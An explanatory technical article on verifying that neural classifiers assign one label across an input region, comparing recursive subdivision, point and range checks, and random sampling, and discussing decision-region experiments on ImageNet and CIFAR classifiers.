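# Verifying region labels of neural classifiers by recursive subdivision: what a consistent label certifies and what it cannot

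## The claim that a classifier gives one label over a region

A neural classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into classes. People mostly test classifiers one input at a time, by feeding in an image or a sensor reading and comparing the output with the correct class. A region label is the claim that the classifier gives one stated class to all of the infinitely many inputs in a region, such as every distance between two and three kilometres at which another aircraft might appear. Recursive subdivision tests that claim by cutting the region into smaller parts, checking each part, and cutting again wherever the check is inconclusive.

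The claim that a classifier gives one label over a region is about the simplest property that can be stated exactly enough to verify. The broader claim that a classifier is right cannot be, because, as Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. The book works instead with properties which say that for any input meeting one condition, the network produces an output meeting another. ISO/IEC (2023) published a methodology for proving robustness properties of neural networks with formal methods, and a draft of a further part uses "stability" for an output that stays the same under specified changes to the input.

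### Scores, boundaries and margins

A neural network computes a function from one list of numbers to another. A classifier's inputs might be pixel values, or the speed and bearing of an aircraft. Its outputs are scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. The network computes these scores through layers of simple operations. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs and affine steps (multiply by constants, add up, shift by a constant) is continuous, and its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases.

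Many classifiers end with softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. It preserves their order, so it doesn't change the label. The aircraft collision-avoidance network that appears throughout this literature picks the lowest score, but negating every score makes that one the highest, so what follows applies to it too.

The inputs that share a label form a decision region. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) defines the region for class j as the set of inputs where the score of j is strictly greater than every other score, so an input whose top score is tied belongs to no region. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top class changes. It usually consists of a few isolated points when one input is free, curves when two are free, and surfaces when three are free. A decision region can have several separate pieces, and it can have holes. Inputs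 of another class can therefore be completely surrounded by the region, and checking only the edge of the surrounding area would miss them.

The margin turns the question "which label?" into a question about the sign of one number. For a stated class j and scores f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, the margin at the input x is

g(x) = fⱼ(x) − max { fₖ(x) : k ≠ j },

the score of the stated class minus the highest score of any other class. If three classes score 4.1, 3.8 and 0.5, the margin of the first is 0.3 and the margin of the second is −0.3. The label j holds at x when the margin there is positive. On a tie the margin is zero, and the label that the program prints then depends on how it breaks ties. Verification programs often keep one difference per rival class, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) does, and the margin is the smallest of these.

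"Margin" also commonly means the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) generally uses the word this way. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes each score margin ten times larger but does not change the boundary or any distance to it. By itself, a large score margin at a point is therefore no evidence that neighbouring inputs share its label.

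### One counterexample against any number of agreeing points

Write R for the region and j for the stated class. The region label is the statement

g(x) > 0 for every x in R.

When R is a box that includes its edges, the margin of a continuous network has a minimum over R, and the claim is true exactly when that minimum is positive. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use their program to check the same condition for a general function over a box. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, fix some inputs and leave the rest free, so the claim is that the label stays the same whatever values the free inputs take. They note that deciding such claims is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every network.

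A counterexample is an input in R that gets another label. One is enough to refute the region label, however the classifier behaves on the rest of R, because the claim covers every input in R. A counterexample is also easy to confirm, since anyone with the network can run it. The rules of the field's annual competition rely on this. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation bears the burden of proof and must supply an input, which the organisers run through the network themselves (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

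Agreement has no such force, however much of it there is. Let R be the interval from 0 to 1, and suppose that someone has run a classifier at a million points of it and found the label j at all of them. Pick two neighbouring points. Let p be the midpoint of the gap between them, and let w be a little less than half the gap's width. The function

b(x) = ReLU(x − p + w) − 2 ReLU(x − p) + ReLU(x − p − w)

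is zero everywhere except between p − w and p + w, where it rises to a peak of height w at p. Now take a classifier whose margin is 1 − 2b(x)/w. Its margin is 1 at each of the million points and −1 at p, so p is a counterexample, and the whole thing needs three ReLUs. The million results fit this classifier exactly as well as they fit one whose margin is 1 everywhere. No reasoning from the results alone can separate the two, and the same construction works against any finite list of points.

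Dips like this also occur in trained networks, though some are smoother in places. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) reports one in a collision-avoidance network, along a single line on which the distance to an intruding aircraft varies. Sampled points showed an unbroken stretch of "weak left" advice, but an exact calculation along the same line found a band of "strong left" in the middle of it.

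The objection does contain the right idea, though. The dip in the example has a slope of 2/w, so a narrower gap requires a steeper fall. A known bound on how fast the margin can change would rule out dips in gaps below a certain width, and agreeing points that are close enough together would then prove that the label holds between them. The proof requires such a bound, and sampling more points cannot replace it.

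### Cells, checks and verdicts

Subdivision replaces one claim about R with many claims about parts of R. A cell is one of the smaller boxes made by cutting the region, or one of the smaller patches if the region is a surface. The subdivision depth of a cell is the number of successive cuts that produce it: R has depth 0, its halves have depth 1, and their halves have depth 2. (This is unrelated to the depth of a network, which is its number of layers.) *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the typical cut as a bisection along one chosen input. A program can also halve a flat patch in both directions at once, dividing it into four cells. Either way, the cells share edges and leave no gaps, so the region label holds on R exactly when it holds on every cell, and a counterexample in any cell refutes it for R.

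A program can examine a cell in two ways. A point check runs the classifier at chosen points of the cell, such as its corners and centre, and compares the labels. A range check computes a lower bound on the margin that holds at every point of the cell. If the bound is positive, the margin is positive throughout the cell. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, make the same distinction between a test, which covers one input, and a proof, which covers the whole set.

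The checks are useful together because a point check can only refute a region label and a range check can only prove one. A range check cannot refute a label because its bound may lie well below the true minimum of the margin, so the bound can be negative even when the margin is positive everywhere.

A simple example, small enough to work through by hand, is a network with one input x and two classes. The score of class 1 is x + 0.3, the score of class 2 is ReLU(2x − 1), and the claim is that class 1 has the higher score everywhere from x = 0 to x = 1. The claim is true because the margin is smallest at the two ends, where it is 0.3. A crude range check subtracts the highest score of class 2 in the cell from the lowest score of class 1 in the cell.

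| Cell | Subdivision depth | Lowest score, class 1 | Highest score, class 2 | Lower bound on margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 | cut |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | cut |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 2 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.05 | proved |

The first bound is far too low because it combines class 1's lowest score, at the left end of the interval, with class 2's highest score, at the right end, and no single input has both. Smaller cells reduce this error. After two rounds of cutting, three cells cover the interval, each with a positive bound, which together prove the region label. Checking only the points 0, 0.5 and 1 would have returned the correct label, class 1, all three times, but the results would have been the same if the classifier had given a different label at 0.6.

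A cell can end with one of three verdicts. It is proved if a range check returned a positive bound, refuted if a point check found a counterexample, and undecided if subdivision stops before either happens. The program of Li and colleagues reports the same three outcomes for a whole region, as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". It returns "unknown" when it reaches its time limit or another limit.

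A cell can remain undecided because the check is weak or because someone stopped subdividing. Had the program in the example stopped at depth 1, the cell from 0.5 to 1 would have been undecided, although the label holds on all of it. Verification researchers distinguish sound checkers, which certify only true claims, from complete checkers, which can certify every true claim (*FAME*, 2026). Range checks with loose bounds are sound but incomplete, so they can leave a cell undecided even when one label holds throughout it. The competition's scoring penalises unsoundness much more than incompleteness. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer.

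### Regions with one, two or three free inputs

Subdivision works best when few inputs are free. Such regions are more common than the size of modern networks might suggest. Fixing most of a controller's inputs produces one. For example, the collision-avoidance network has five inputs, and fixing three of them leaves a flat region in the other two. Networks that represent solid shapes have only three inputs, the coordinates of a point in space, and the sign of the output labels the point as inside or outside the shape, as Sharp and Jacobson (2022) explain in *Spelunking the Deep*. Image classifiers take thousands of pixel values, but a point on a path between two images can be described by one coordinate, and a point on a surface stretched between four images by two. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) subdivide such surfaces in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image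 Classifiers*.

Suppose a program repeatedly subdivides such a region, and every check at every depth returns the same label. What does this imply about the inputs in the region that the classifier has never received?

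## Rechecking labels at points, and what it misses

If labels are checked only at points, agreement at every depth proves nothing about the inputs between those points. The usual sampled procedure also stops subdividing a cell once the sampled labels in it agree, which makes it even weaker than it looks.

### Stopping when the labels agree

The procedure needs only the classifier's labels, so it doesn't require access to the weights. With two free inputs, it works as follows.

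1. Take the whole region as the first cell, at subdivision depth 0.
2. Run the classifier at the cell's four corners and its centre.
3. If the five labels agree, give the whole cell that label and leave it alone.
4. If they differ, cut the cell into four and return to step 2 for each quarter.
5. At the depth limit, stop cutting and mark any cell whose labels still differ as mixed.

With one free input, the points are the two ends and the midpoint. With three, they are the eight corners and the centre.

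A disagreement between two points refutes the region label and helps locate the decision boundary. If the margin is positive at one point and negative at the other, a continuous network's margin must be zero somewhere on the line segment between them. Repeatedly halving the segment and keeping a half whose ends disagree locates a boundary point to within a millionth of the original distance after twenty steps. Once the procedure finds its first disagreement, it only does this kind of search.

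Matching labels at the checked points do not prove that the whole cell has that label. Suppose a classifier on the unit square returns class A everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.2 around the point (0.25, 0.5), where it returns class B. The disc fills about an eighth of the square. The nearest checked point is the centre of the square, 0.25 away from the middle of the disc, so all five labels are A and the program stops at depth 0. Raising the depth limit from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing, because the limit only affects cells whose labels differ, so the region label still rests on five runs of the classifier. The program would also stop after five points if the classifier returned A everywhere.

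The program can also miss an island of another class after it has subdivided the region. When a boundary crosses the region, the program cuts small cells along the boundary and leaves large cells on either side where the checked labels agree, so it can miss an island inside one of those large cells. Checking extra points in large cells makes this less likely. Swaminathan and Akgün add a grid of points to the larger patches of their image surfaces, but they check small patches only at the four corners and describe the grid spacing as "a sampling rule, not a guarantee".

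### A network that agrees at half a million grid points

The obvious fix is to subdivide every cell to a chosen depth, even if its labels agree. The checked points then form an even grid, and with one free input, any island of a different label wider than the grid spacing must contain a checked point. Narrower islands can still fall between the points, and an example with a small network shows how much of a region they can fill.

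The network consists of copies of one function, the tent:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

The tent rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its outputs on this interval also lie between 0 and 1, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the output of one tent is a valid input to the next. In T(T(x)), the inner tent runs through every value from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, so the outer tent rises and falls once. The inner tent runs back through the same values as x goes from 1/2 to 1, so the outer tent rises and falls again. The result has two teeth, each half as wide as the original. Each further tent doubles the number of teeth, so k tents in a row produce 2^(k−1) teeth, all of height 1. Telgarsky (2016) proves the exact formula in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*.

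To turn this into a classifier, let the score for "high" be the output of the last tent and the score for "low" be 1/2 everywhere. The region label to test is "low" for every input from 0 to 1.

The label is "low" at every multiple of 1/2^(k−1). Each tent doubles either x or the distance from x to 1, which halves the denominator if x is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. After k − 1 tents the value is 0 or 1, and the last tent sends both to 0. With k = 4, for example, the input 3/8 becomes 3/4, then 1/2, then 1, then 0. Forced bisection of this four-tent classifier gives the following labels.

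| Subdivision depth | Number of cells | Labels at all cell ends | Labels at all cell centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | low | low |
| 1 | 2 | low | low |
| 2 | 4 | low | low |
| 3 | 8 | low | high |

Yet exactly half of the interval is labeled "high". Each tooth is above 1/2 over the middle half of its width, so the label changes twice per tooth, or 2^k times in all.

With k = 20 the network has 40 ReLUs. Bisecting to depth 19 and checking the ends of every cell takes 524,289 points. The network labels all of them "low", although the label changes 1,048,576 times between them. The scores don't reveal these changes either, because the margin of "low" at each of these points is 0.5, the highest value it reaches anywhere. A program that also checked the centres would find complete agreement from depth 0 to depth 18, but at depth 19 the network would label all 524,288 centres "high". For any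 depth limit, adding enough tents puts the first disagreement beyond it. The procedure that stops on agreement checks only 0, 1/2 and 1 for any k of 2 or more.

Random points would quickly show that this classifier does not label the whole interval "low", since ten points drawn uniformly would all return "low" with probability 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. The grid fails because its points coincide with the zeros of the function, and adding points in the same pattern does not help until the spacing is smaller than the width of a tooth. Random sampling can bound the share of a region that plausibly has another label, but it cannot show that the share is zero. If a single island of another label covered one millionth of the interval, ten random points would miss it about 99,999 times in 100,000.

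Telgarsky devised the construction to show what extra layers add to a network. Adding two functions made of straight pieces gives at most the sum of their numbers of pieces, whereas feeding one into the other can multiply them. Forty ReLUs in a single layer produce at most 41 straight pieces along a line, and each piece can cross the threshold of 1/2 only once, so the label changes at most 41 times. The same forty, arranged two to a layer, produce the million changes above. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) states that a deep network with two nodes per layer can perfectly fit 2^k evenly spaced points with alternating labels, while shallow networks get at least a sixth of them wrong unless they have exponentially many nodes. When checking labels at points, we therefore can't assume that a small network has few label changes.

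A trained classifier is unlikely to behave like this, according to Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019). They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and most of the teeth disappeared. They also trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted the linear pieces along lines through the input space. A linear piece is a part of the input space on which a ReLU network computes a single affine function. The number of pieces stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training, far below the exponential maximum.

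This makes a million alternations along a line implausible in practice. It is much weaker evidence that a region label is correct, because a narrow dip in the margin takes only a few linear pieces, and a network with a thousand neurons has many more than that. The hidden band of "strong left" advice that Sotoudeh and Thakur found in a collision-avoidance network was such a dip and did not require a sawtooth.

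### Why no finite set of points is enough

The three-ReLU dip that can hide between two neighbouring points on a line has a counterpart for any number of inputs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, build it from one-dimensional ramps. For a chosen point y with coordinates y₁, …, y_d and a number M that sets the steepness, define for each coordinate

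hᵢ(x) = M ReLU(xᵢ − yᵢ + 1/M) − 2M ReLU(xᵢ − yᵢ).

This equals 1 when xᵢ = yᵢ and is positive only when xᵢ is within 1/M of yᵢ. The bump combines the coordinates:

B(x) = ReLU(h₁(x) + … + h_d(x) − (d − 1)).

Each of the d terms is at most 1, so their sum exceeds d − 1 only where all of them are positive. The bump therefore has height 1 at y and is zero outside a box of side 2/M around y. Building it takes three ReLUs for one free input, five for two and seven for three.

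This bump extends the argument from the line to any ReLU classifier and any finite list of query points. We centre the bump on an unlisted input y, make it narrow enough to miss every listed point, and subtract a large enough multiple of it from the stated class's score to exceed the margin at y.

This problem remains even if a procedure chooses each point based on the earlier results, as subdivision does. The bump can be placed away from every point that the procedure checks on the original classifier. The first result on the altered classifier is then the same, so the procedure picks the same second point, and so on until it reaches the same verdict.

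Choosing the query points at random helps only in part. Berner and colleagues handle this case by filling the region with non-overlapping candidate bumps, at least twice as many as there are query points. Each point can fall in at most one bump, so at least half of the bumps contain no query point, wherever the points are. If someone picks one of the bumps at random and hides it in the region, the procedure misses it with probability at least one half.

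The main theorem of Berner and colleagues gives the number of samples any method needs to recover the scores, rather than the labels, of an unknown ReLU network to a given accuracy at every point. For 15 inputs, seven layers and coefficients of at most 2, an accuracy of 1/1024 would take more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so regions with one to three free inputs need far fewer samples, but the argument about labels still applies to them.

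Their experiments suggest that such spikes can occur without an adversary. They generated networks with random weights and trained other networks to imitate them from samples. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the average was 0.00024. The difference came from spikes in the original network between the sampled points.

A limit on how steeply the margin can change would close the gap, as it would on the line, and so would some limits on the weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that if every copy of the tent is scaled by a factor a, no larger than 1/2, the composition of k copies is a(2a)^(k−1) T(x). This is a single tooth no higher than 1/2, so the classifier above would return "low" throughout. The paper also proves that the size of the weights needed to represent the full sawtooth, measured by a suitable norm, grows exponentially with k. But someone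 who can only query the classifier has to assume such a limit, because establishing it requires access to the weights.

### Adaptive decision maps

For some purposes an assumption is good enough, and adaptive point checks then save a lot of computation. A decision map is an image in which each pixel stands for one input to a classifier and the colour shows its label. Engineers use these maps to see how a classifier divides up its inputs. The ordinary way to compute one is to use a second program to convert every pixel's position into a full input, then run the classifier on each input. For most methods this takes about ten seconds at 250 by 250 pixels, too slow for someone who wants a new map after every change to the classifier.

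Grosu, Wang and Telea (2024), in *Computing Fast and Accurate Decision Boundary Maps*, start from a coarse grid of square blocks and run the classifier only at the centre of each. If a block has the same label as the blocks above, below, left and right of it, the program colours the whole block. If any neighbour differs, it cuts the block into four and repeats the comparison, down to single pixels if necessary. It first processes large blocks that have many neighbours with different labels.

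On a 256 by 256 pixel map for a small MNIST classifier, the method's result differed from the map computed at every pixel at 8 of 65,536 pixels, or about 0.012%. Over a range of map sizes, the method was more than ten times faster than computing every pixel. Grosu and colleagues say the method assumes that every zone of one label is thicker than a starting block, and that smaller details may be lost.

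Any one of the eight wrong pixels might be the only counterexample to a region label, even though eight wrong pixels do not matter in a picture. The full map is also just a denser set of point checks, so the error of 0.012% measures how well a few points predict the labels at many points and does not cover the inputs between the pixels.

The method saves more time when the boundaries are simple. *Computing Fast and Accurate Maps for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Grosu and Telea, 2025), which extends the method, reports a speed-up of roughly five times overall. On one map with very irregular boundaries, the speed-up was only 15% because the program had to cut so many blocks.

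Following the boundary itself can take even fewer queries, as in *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with one input on each side of a boundary, closes in on the boundary by repeated halving, and then walks along it in small steps, checking points on both sides. On one standard test function this took 973 queries, compared with 14,641 for a grid with the same spacing. Each recorded point is guaranteed to lie within a chosen distance of a true boundary, because it has a neighbour that close with the opposite label. The guarantee covers only the boundary that the walk follows. The walk ends when it returns to its starting point, so it misses any island elsewhere in the region that has its own separate boundary.

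## A test on image classifiers: 6,000 surfaces checked by subdivision

Adaptive point checks can also explore the decision regions of image classifiers, whose inputs have too many dimensions to map. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) asked whether all the images that a classifier gives one label lie in a single connected region. Their program draws a straight line between two such images. If sampled points on the line have another label, it moves the midpoint to a nearby input with the right label and repeats the process on each half. They tried 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings, on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some pairs were two ordinary photographs. In others, one image was a photograph of something else, or random noise, altered slightly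 to receive the label. The results suggested that a path within the region always exists, and on average the paths were only 0.01% longer than a straight line. The sampled points were 10,000 times closer together than the two images, but Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a formal certificate, since the boundary "can meander between neighbouring points".

### Filling a loop

A path within a decision region shows that the two images it joins belong to the same piece of the region, but that piece may have a hole through it. To look for such holes, Swaminathan and Akgün joined four images with the same label into a loop, using four paths built by the method of Fawzi and colleagues. A surface can span the loop without leaving the region unless the loop winds around a hole, like a string tied around a pole, in which case every spanning surface must cross the hole. A connected region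 is called simply connected if every loop in it can be spanned by a surface that stays inside the region.

A ball-shaped island of another class does not block a loop, because in three or more dimensions the surface can bend around it. A hole blocks the loop only if it extends through all the remaining dimensions, as the pole does. A decision region can therefore be simply connected and still surround any number of islands with other labels.

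### Cutting patches and moving their corners

Each surface is a region with two free inputs, u and v, which both run from 0 to 1. The program starts with a single patch that blends the four images z₀₀, z₁₀, z₀₁ and z₁₁:

Q(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v) z₀₀ + u(1 − v) z₁₀ + (1 − u)v z₀₁ + uv z₁₁.

At the centre of the patch, for example, the input is the average of the four images. The program then works as follows.

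1. If the patch is larger than a size threshold, run the classifier on a grid of points across it. Accept the patch if every point has the right label.
2. If the patch is no larger than the threshold, accept it if its four corners have the right label.
3. Cut any patch that fails into four, which adds new corners at its centre and at the middle of each edge.
4. If a new corner has the wrong label, move it until the label is right. Corners on the loop itself stay where they are.
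5. Stop at subdivision depth 14. If any patch is still failing there, the whole construction counts as unresolved.

The grid on the first patch has at least 129 points per side, or 16,641 in all. On smaller patches, the program sets the spacing from an estimate of the patch's size, with at most 513 points per side.

The size of a patch is the largest distance between any two of its corners. One unit of distance is a change of one grey level, out of 256, in every colour value of every pixel. The threshold in the main experiments is half a unit. The distance is a kind of average (a root mean square, weighted by colour channel), so even a small distance can include a large change to a single value. In an image with 3,072 colour values, changing all of them by half a level gives about the same distance as changing one of them by 28 levels.

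The program moves a corner using DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear near the corner, calculates the step that would reach the right label, and repeats this up to 50 times. The program then uses ten rounds of halving to bring the corner back towards the boundary while keeping the right label. This repair needs the classifier's scores and their gradients, although acceptance depends only on labels.

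Repair also changes what the program tests. A wrong label would end the test of a fixed region, but here the program moves the offending corner and continues with a different surface. An accepted result is therefore evidence that a surface with one label exists, but it does not support the region label on the original surface. Only the check on the first patch, before any repair, tests whether the classifier gives one label to every blend of four particular images.

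### Every ImageNet loop accepted

Swaminathan and Akgün tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, using one loop per classifier for each of the 1,000 classes. The program accepted a surface for each of the 6,000 loops.

| Classifier | Loops accepted | First patch accepted uncut | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
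| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The depth limit played no part in these results, since the deepest construction reached level 10 of 14.

Based on the percentages in the table, the program accepted 1,388 first patches without any cutting. On the other 4,612, the grid contained at least one input with another label. So for about 77% of the loops, the program refuted the region label on the plain blend of four images and then found a different surface that passed.

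A straight line between two images is more likely to keep one label than a patch blended from four. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set of a small two-class network, and 89% of the lines between them stayed within the "ship" label. Paths made of several lines connected every pair within that label. Fawzi and colleagues found that a random blend of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, and that the share fell as they blended more images. A patch made from four images contains a surface of blends, and the region label fails if any one of them has a different label.

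The 6,000 loops are not a random sample of the loops in these decision regions. For each class, Swaminathan and Akgün used the first four images that the classifier assigned to it and whose label did not change after saving and reloading. They completed 61 of the constructions after the initial run, though none of these had failed in an attempt to fill a loop. In 37 of them, the program had stopped because of an invalid image, which they replaced with another from the same class. The other 24 were missing an output, so they ran those constructions again.

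Joining the same four images in a different order gives a different loop. Swaminathan and Akgün tried the two other possible orders for 200 classes in each of two classifiers, and the program accepted all 800 additional loops. In the typical class, the worst order needed about twice as many patches as the best, but in a tenth of the ConvNeXt-Tiny classes it needed over 1,300 times as many. The number of patches also depends on which images are joined. Of two ResNet-50 loops through images labelled "bullfrog", one passed as a single patch and the other needed 34,462 patches and 24,393 repairs.

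### Trained and untrained networks

The comparison with untrained networks suggests that the procedure can fail, and that its repair method is not strong enough to find the right label almost anywhere. The comparison used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Swaminathan and Akgün trained two copies of a compact network from different random starting weights, and both reached about 68% accuracy. They built ten loops per class from six images, which made 1,000 loops for each network, and the program accepted all 2,000.

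An untrained network is hard to test this way because it gives nearly every input the same label. One gave all 10,000 test images the same class. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore subtracted from each class's score its average over the test images, so that more classes would have the highest score for some inputs. This left 1,520 loops for two such networks. The program accepted 877 of them (58%) and reached the depth limit on the other 643. On the first patches, before any repair, 7% of the sampled points had the right label, against 82% for the trained networks.

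So the procedure can fail, and it often did on classifiers whose regions were hard to fill. This doesn't show that training removes holes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because adjusting the scores produces a different classifier with different decision regions. An unresolved loop may also have a filling that the program did not find within its limits. It is also unclear when in training the loops become easy to fill. Networks saved at four points between epoch 1 and epoch 30 showed no steady trend in the number of patches.

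### A region with a known hole

The more informative control uses a region whose shape is known exactly. An input with 3,072 coordinates belongs to the region if two particular coordinates place it inside a flat ring. The other 3,070 coordinates have no effect, so the hole in the ring extends through all of them and a surface cannot bend around it. A loop that winds around the hole therefore has no filling, however small the hole is, and any acceptance of a surface for such a loop is an error.

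| Radius of hole | Patches left at depth limit | Verdict on the winding loop |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14,732 | left unresolved |
| 4 | 1,456 | left unresolved |
| 1 | 96 | left unresolved |
| 0.5 | 24 | left unresolved |
| 0.25 | none | wrongly accepted |
| 0.1 | none | wrongly accepted |
| 0.05 | none | wrongly accepted |

The size threshold was 0.5, as in the main experiments. The program therefore missed holes with a radius of at most half the threshold, and left the loop unresolved when the radius was at least the threshold. At every radius, a loop in the same region that did not wind around the hole passed without any cutting.

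Geometry explains the change between radii of 0.5 and 0.25. Any surface across the loop must have a patch that covers the centre of the hole. All four corners of that patch have the right label, so they lie outside the hole, at a distance of at least its radius r from the centre. Because the corners surround the centre, the directions from the centre to some pair of them differ by at least 120 degrees, so that pair is at least √3 × r apart. A hole can therefore go undetected inside a patch no more than 0.5 across only if r is at most 0.5/√3, or about 0.29. Of the radii tested, only those of 0.25 and below are within this limit.

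This limit applies to a round hole in two coordinates. Swaminathan and Akgün warn that their table does not give a general minimum size for the holes the method can detect. A narrow slit many units long could still pass between the corners of a patch.

The control also exposed a problem in the software. For the hole of radius 12, the loop cannot have a filling, but the program returned a complete mesh of 73,249 patches and set its success flag to true. Of these patches, 14,732 had met neither the grid criterion nor the size criterion, and the program had kept them only because it had reached its depth limit. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore ignore the flag and accept a construction only if no patch is left at the depth limit. All 6,000 ImageNet constructions meet this stricter condition.

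### Wrong labels inside accepted patches

Swaminathan and Akgün rechecked two of the accepted Swin-T surfaces by running the classifier on a new grid of 65 by 65 points across each. Six of the 8,450 points had the wrong label. All six were on the same surface, in small patches that the program had accepted based on their four corners.

These six points refute the region label on the second surface, even though it had passed every check. The surface that the program returned is not a proper filling of the loop, though further cutting and repair might find one. The audit also left many patches on the second surface without a new check, because that surface has 14,161 patches, more than three for every audit point. Two surfaces are too few to estimate how many of the other 5,998 have the same fault.

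The surfaces can also have tiny cracks. Where a large patch borders two smaller ones, the program may have moved the corner that the smaller ones share off the large patch's straight edge. In three meshes that Swaminathan and Akgün examined, the widest crack was about a millionth of the size threshold. They do not claim that this holds for other meshes.

### The cost of a smaller threshold

A lower size threshold leaves less room for holes and wrong labels inside the patches but requires more patches. Swaminathan and Akgün compared four thresholds on the same 112 loops.

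| Size threshold | Mean number of patches | Growth from previous row | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2,636 | 3.21 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 8,899 | 3.38 | 10 |
| 0.125 | 29,514 | 3.32 | 11 |

The number of patches grows by a factor of 36 over three halvings, an average factor of about 3.3 per halving (the cube root of 36). Each cut replaces one patch with four, so cutting every patch at each halving would multiply the number by four. Cutting about 77% of them each time would give a factor of roughly 3.3 (1 + 3 × 0.77).

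The growth shows no sign of levelling off, which suggests that most patches, by number if not by area, keep failing until they are small enough to pass on their corners alone. If the surfaces ran mostly through places where the label was secure, large patches would pass the grid check and lowering the threshold would add few new ones. The repair method probably contributes to these failures, because it leaves each moved corner just inside the decision boundary, and a patch between several such corners can easily cross the boundary again.

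These 112 loops were selected because the program had accepted them at all four thresholds, so the table cannot be used to estimate the success rate. They also seem easier than most, since at the standard threshold of 0.5 they needed, on average, a fifth as many patches as the 6,000 loops in the main experiment. Among all recorded attempts at the other thresholds, repair failed on 6 of 249 loops at a threshold of 1, on 4 of 218 at 0.25 and on 3 of 121 at 0.125. An earlier version of the paper reported success on all of 100 ResNet-50 loops at every threshold, with a stronger repair setting. According to the current version, the saved runs do not support such a claim in general.

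No threshold above zero would turn these checks into a proof. Swaminathan and Akgün describe the ideal result as a continuous map from the whole square into the decision region, with the loop as its edge, and they name "certified guarantees between sampled points" as a way to strengthen the work. Such a guarantee would have to cover the interior of every patch, including the small ones, and the patches would have to meet without cracks. The four paths that form the loop would also need a guarantee between sampled points, because the program has checked them only at those points.

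## What agreement among random samples proves

Random sampling gives an upper bound on the share of a region that has another label, and it requires no access to the network's weights and no assumption about the network's size.

Let q be the share of the region where the classifier gives another label. A uniformly random point agrees with the stated label with probability 1 − q, so n independent points all agree with probability (1 − q)^n. Now choose a small number δ, such as 0.05. If q is greater than 1 − δ^(1/n), the probability of full agreement is less than δ. After n samples that all agree, we can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that

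q ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.30%. Lowering it to one in a million at the same confidence takes about 3 million samples. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many samples for the same limit. The samples can also come from any other stated distribution, and q is then the probability of another label under that distribution.

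The 95% confidence means that if someone applied the procedure to many classifiers whose shares were all above the limit, fewer than 5% of them would pass. It does not mean that a classifier that has passed has a 95% chance of having a share below the limit, because that chance also depends on how common classifiers above the limit are.

The derivation doesn't use the number of free inputs, so 1,000 samples give the same limit whether there is one free input or 3,072. It doesn't use the arrangement of the exceptions either, which is why a few random points would reveal exceptions in the tent network.

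Estimating the share of a region where the label differs takes many more samples when some of them disagree than when they all agree. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of a sampled average. An estimate within two percentage points at 99.95% confidence takes about 10,400 samples. If all samples agree, about 380 are enough to show at the same confidence that the share is at most 2%.

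### What a small share leaves open

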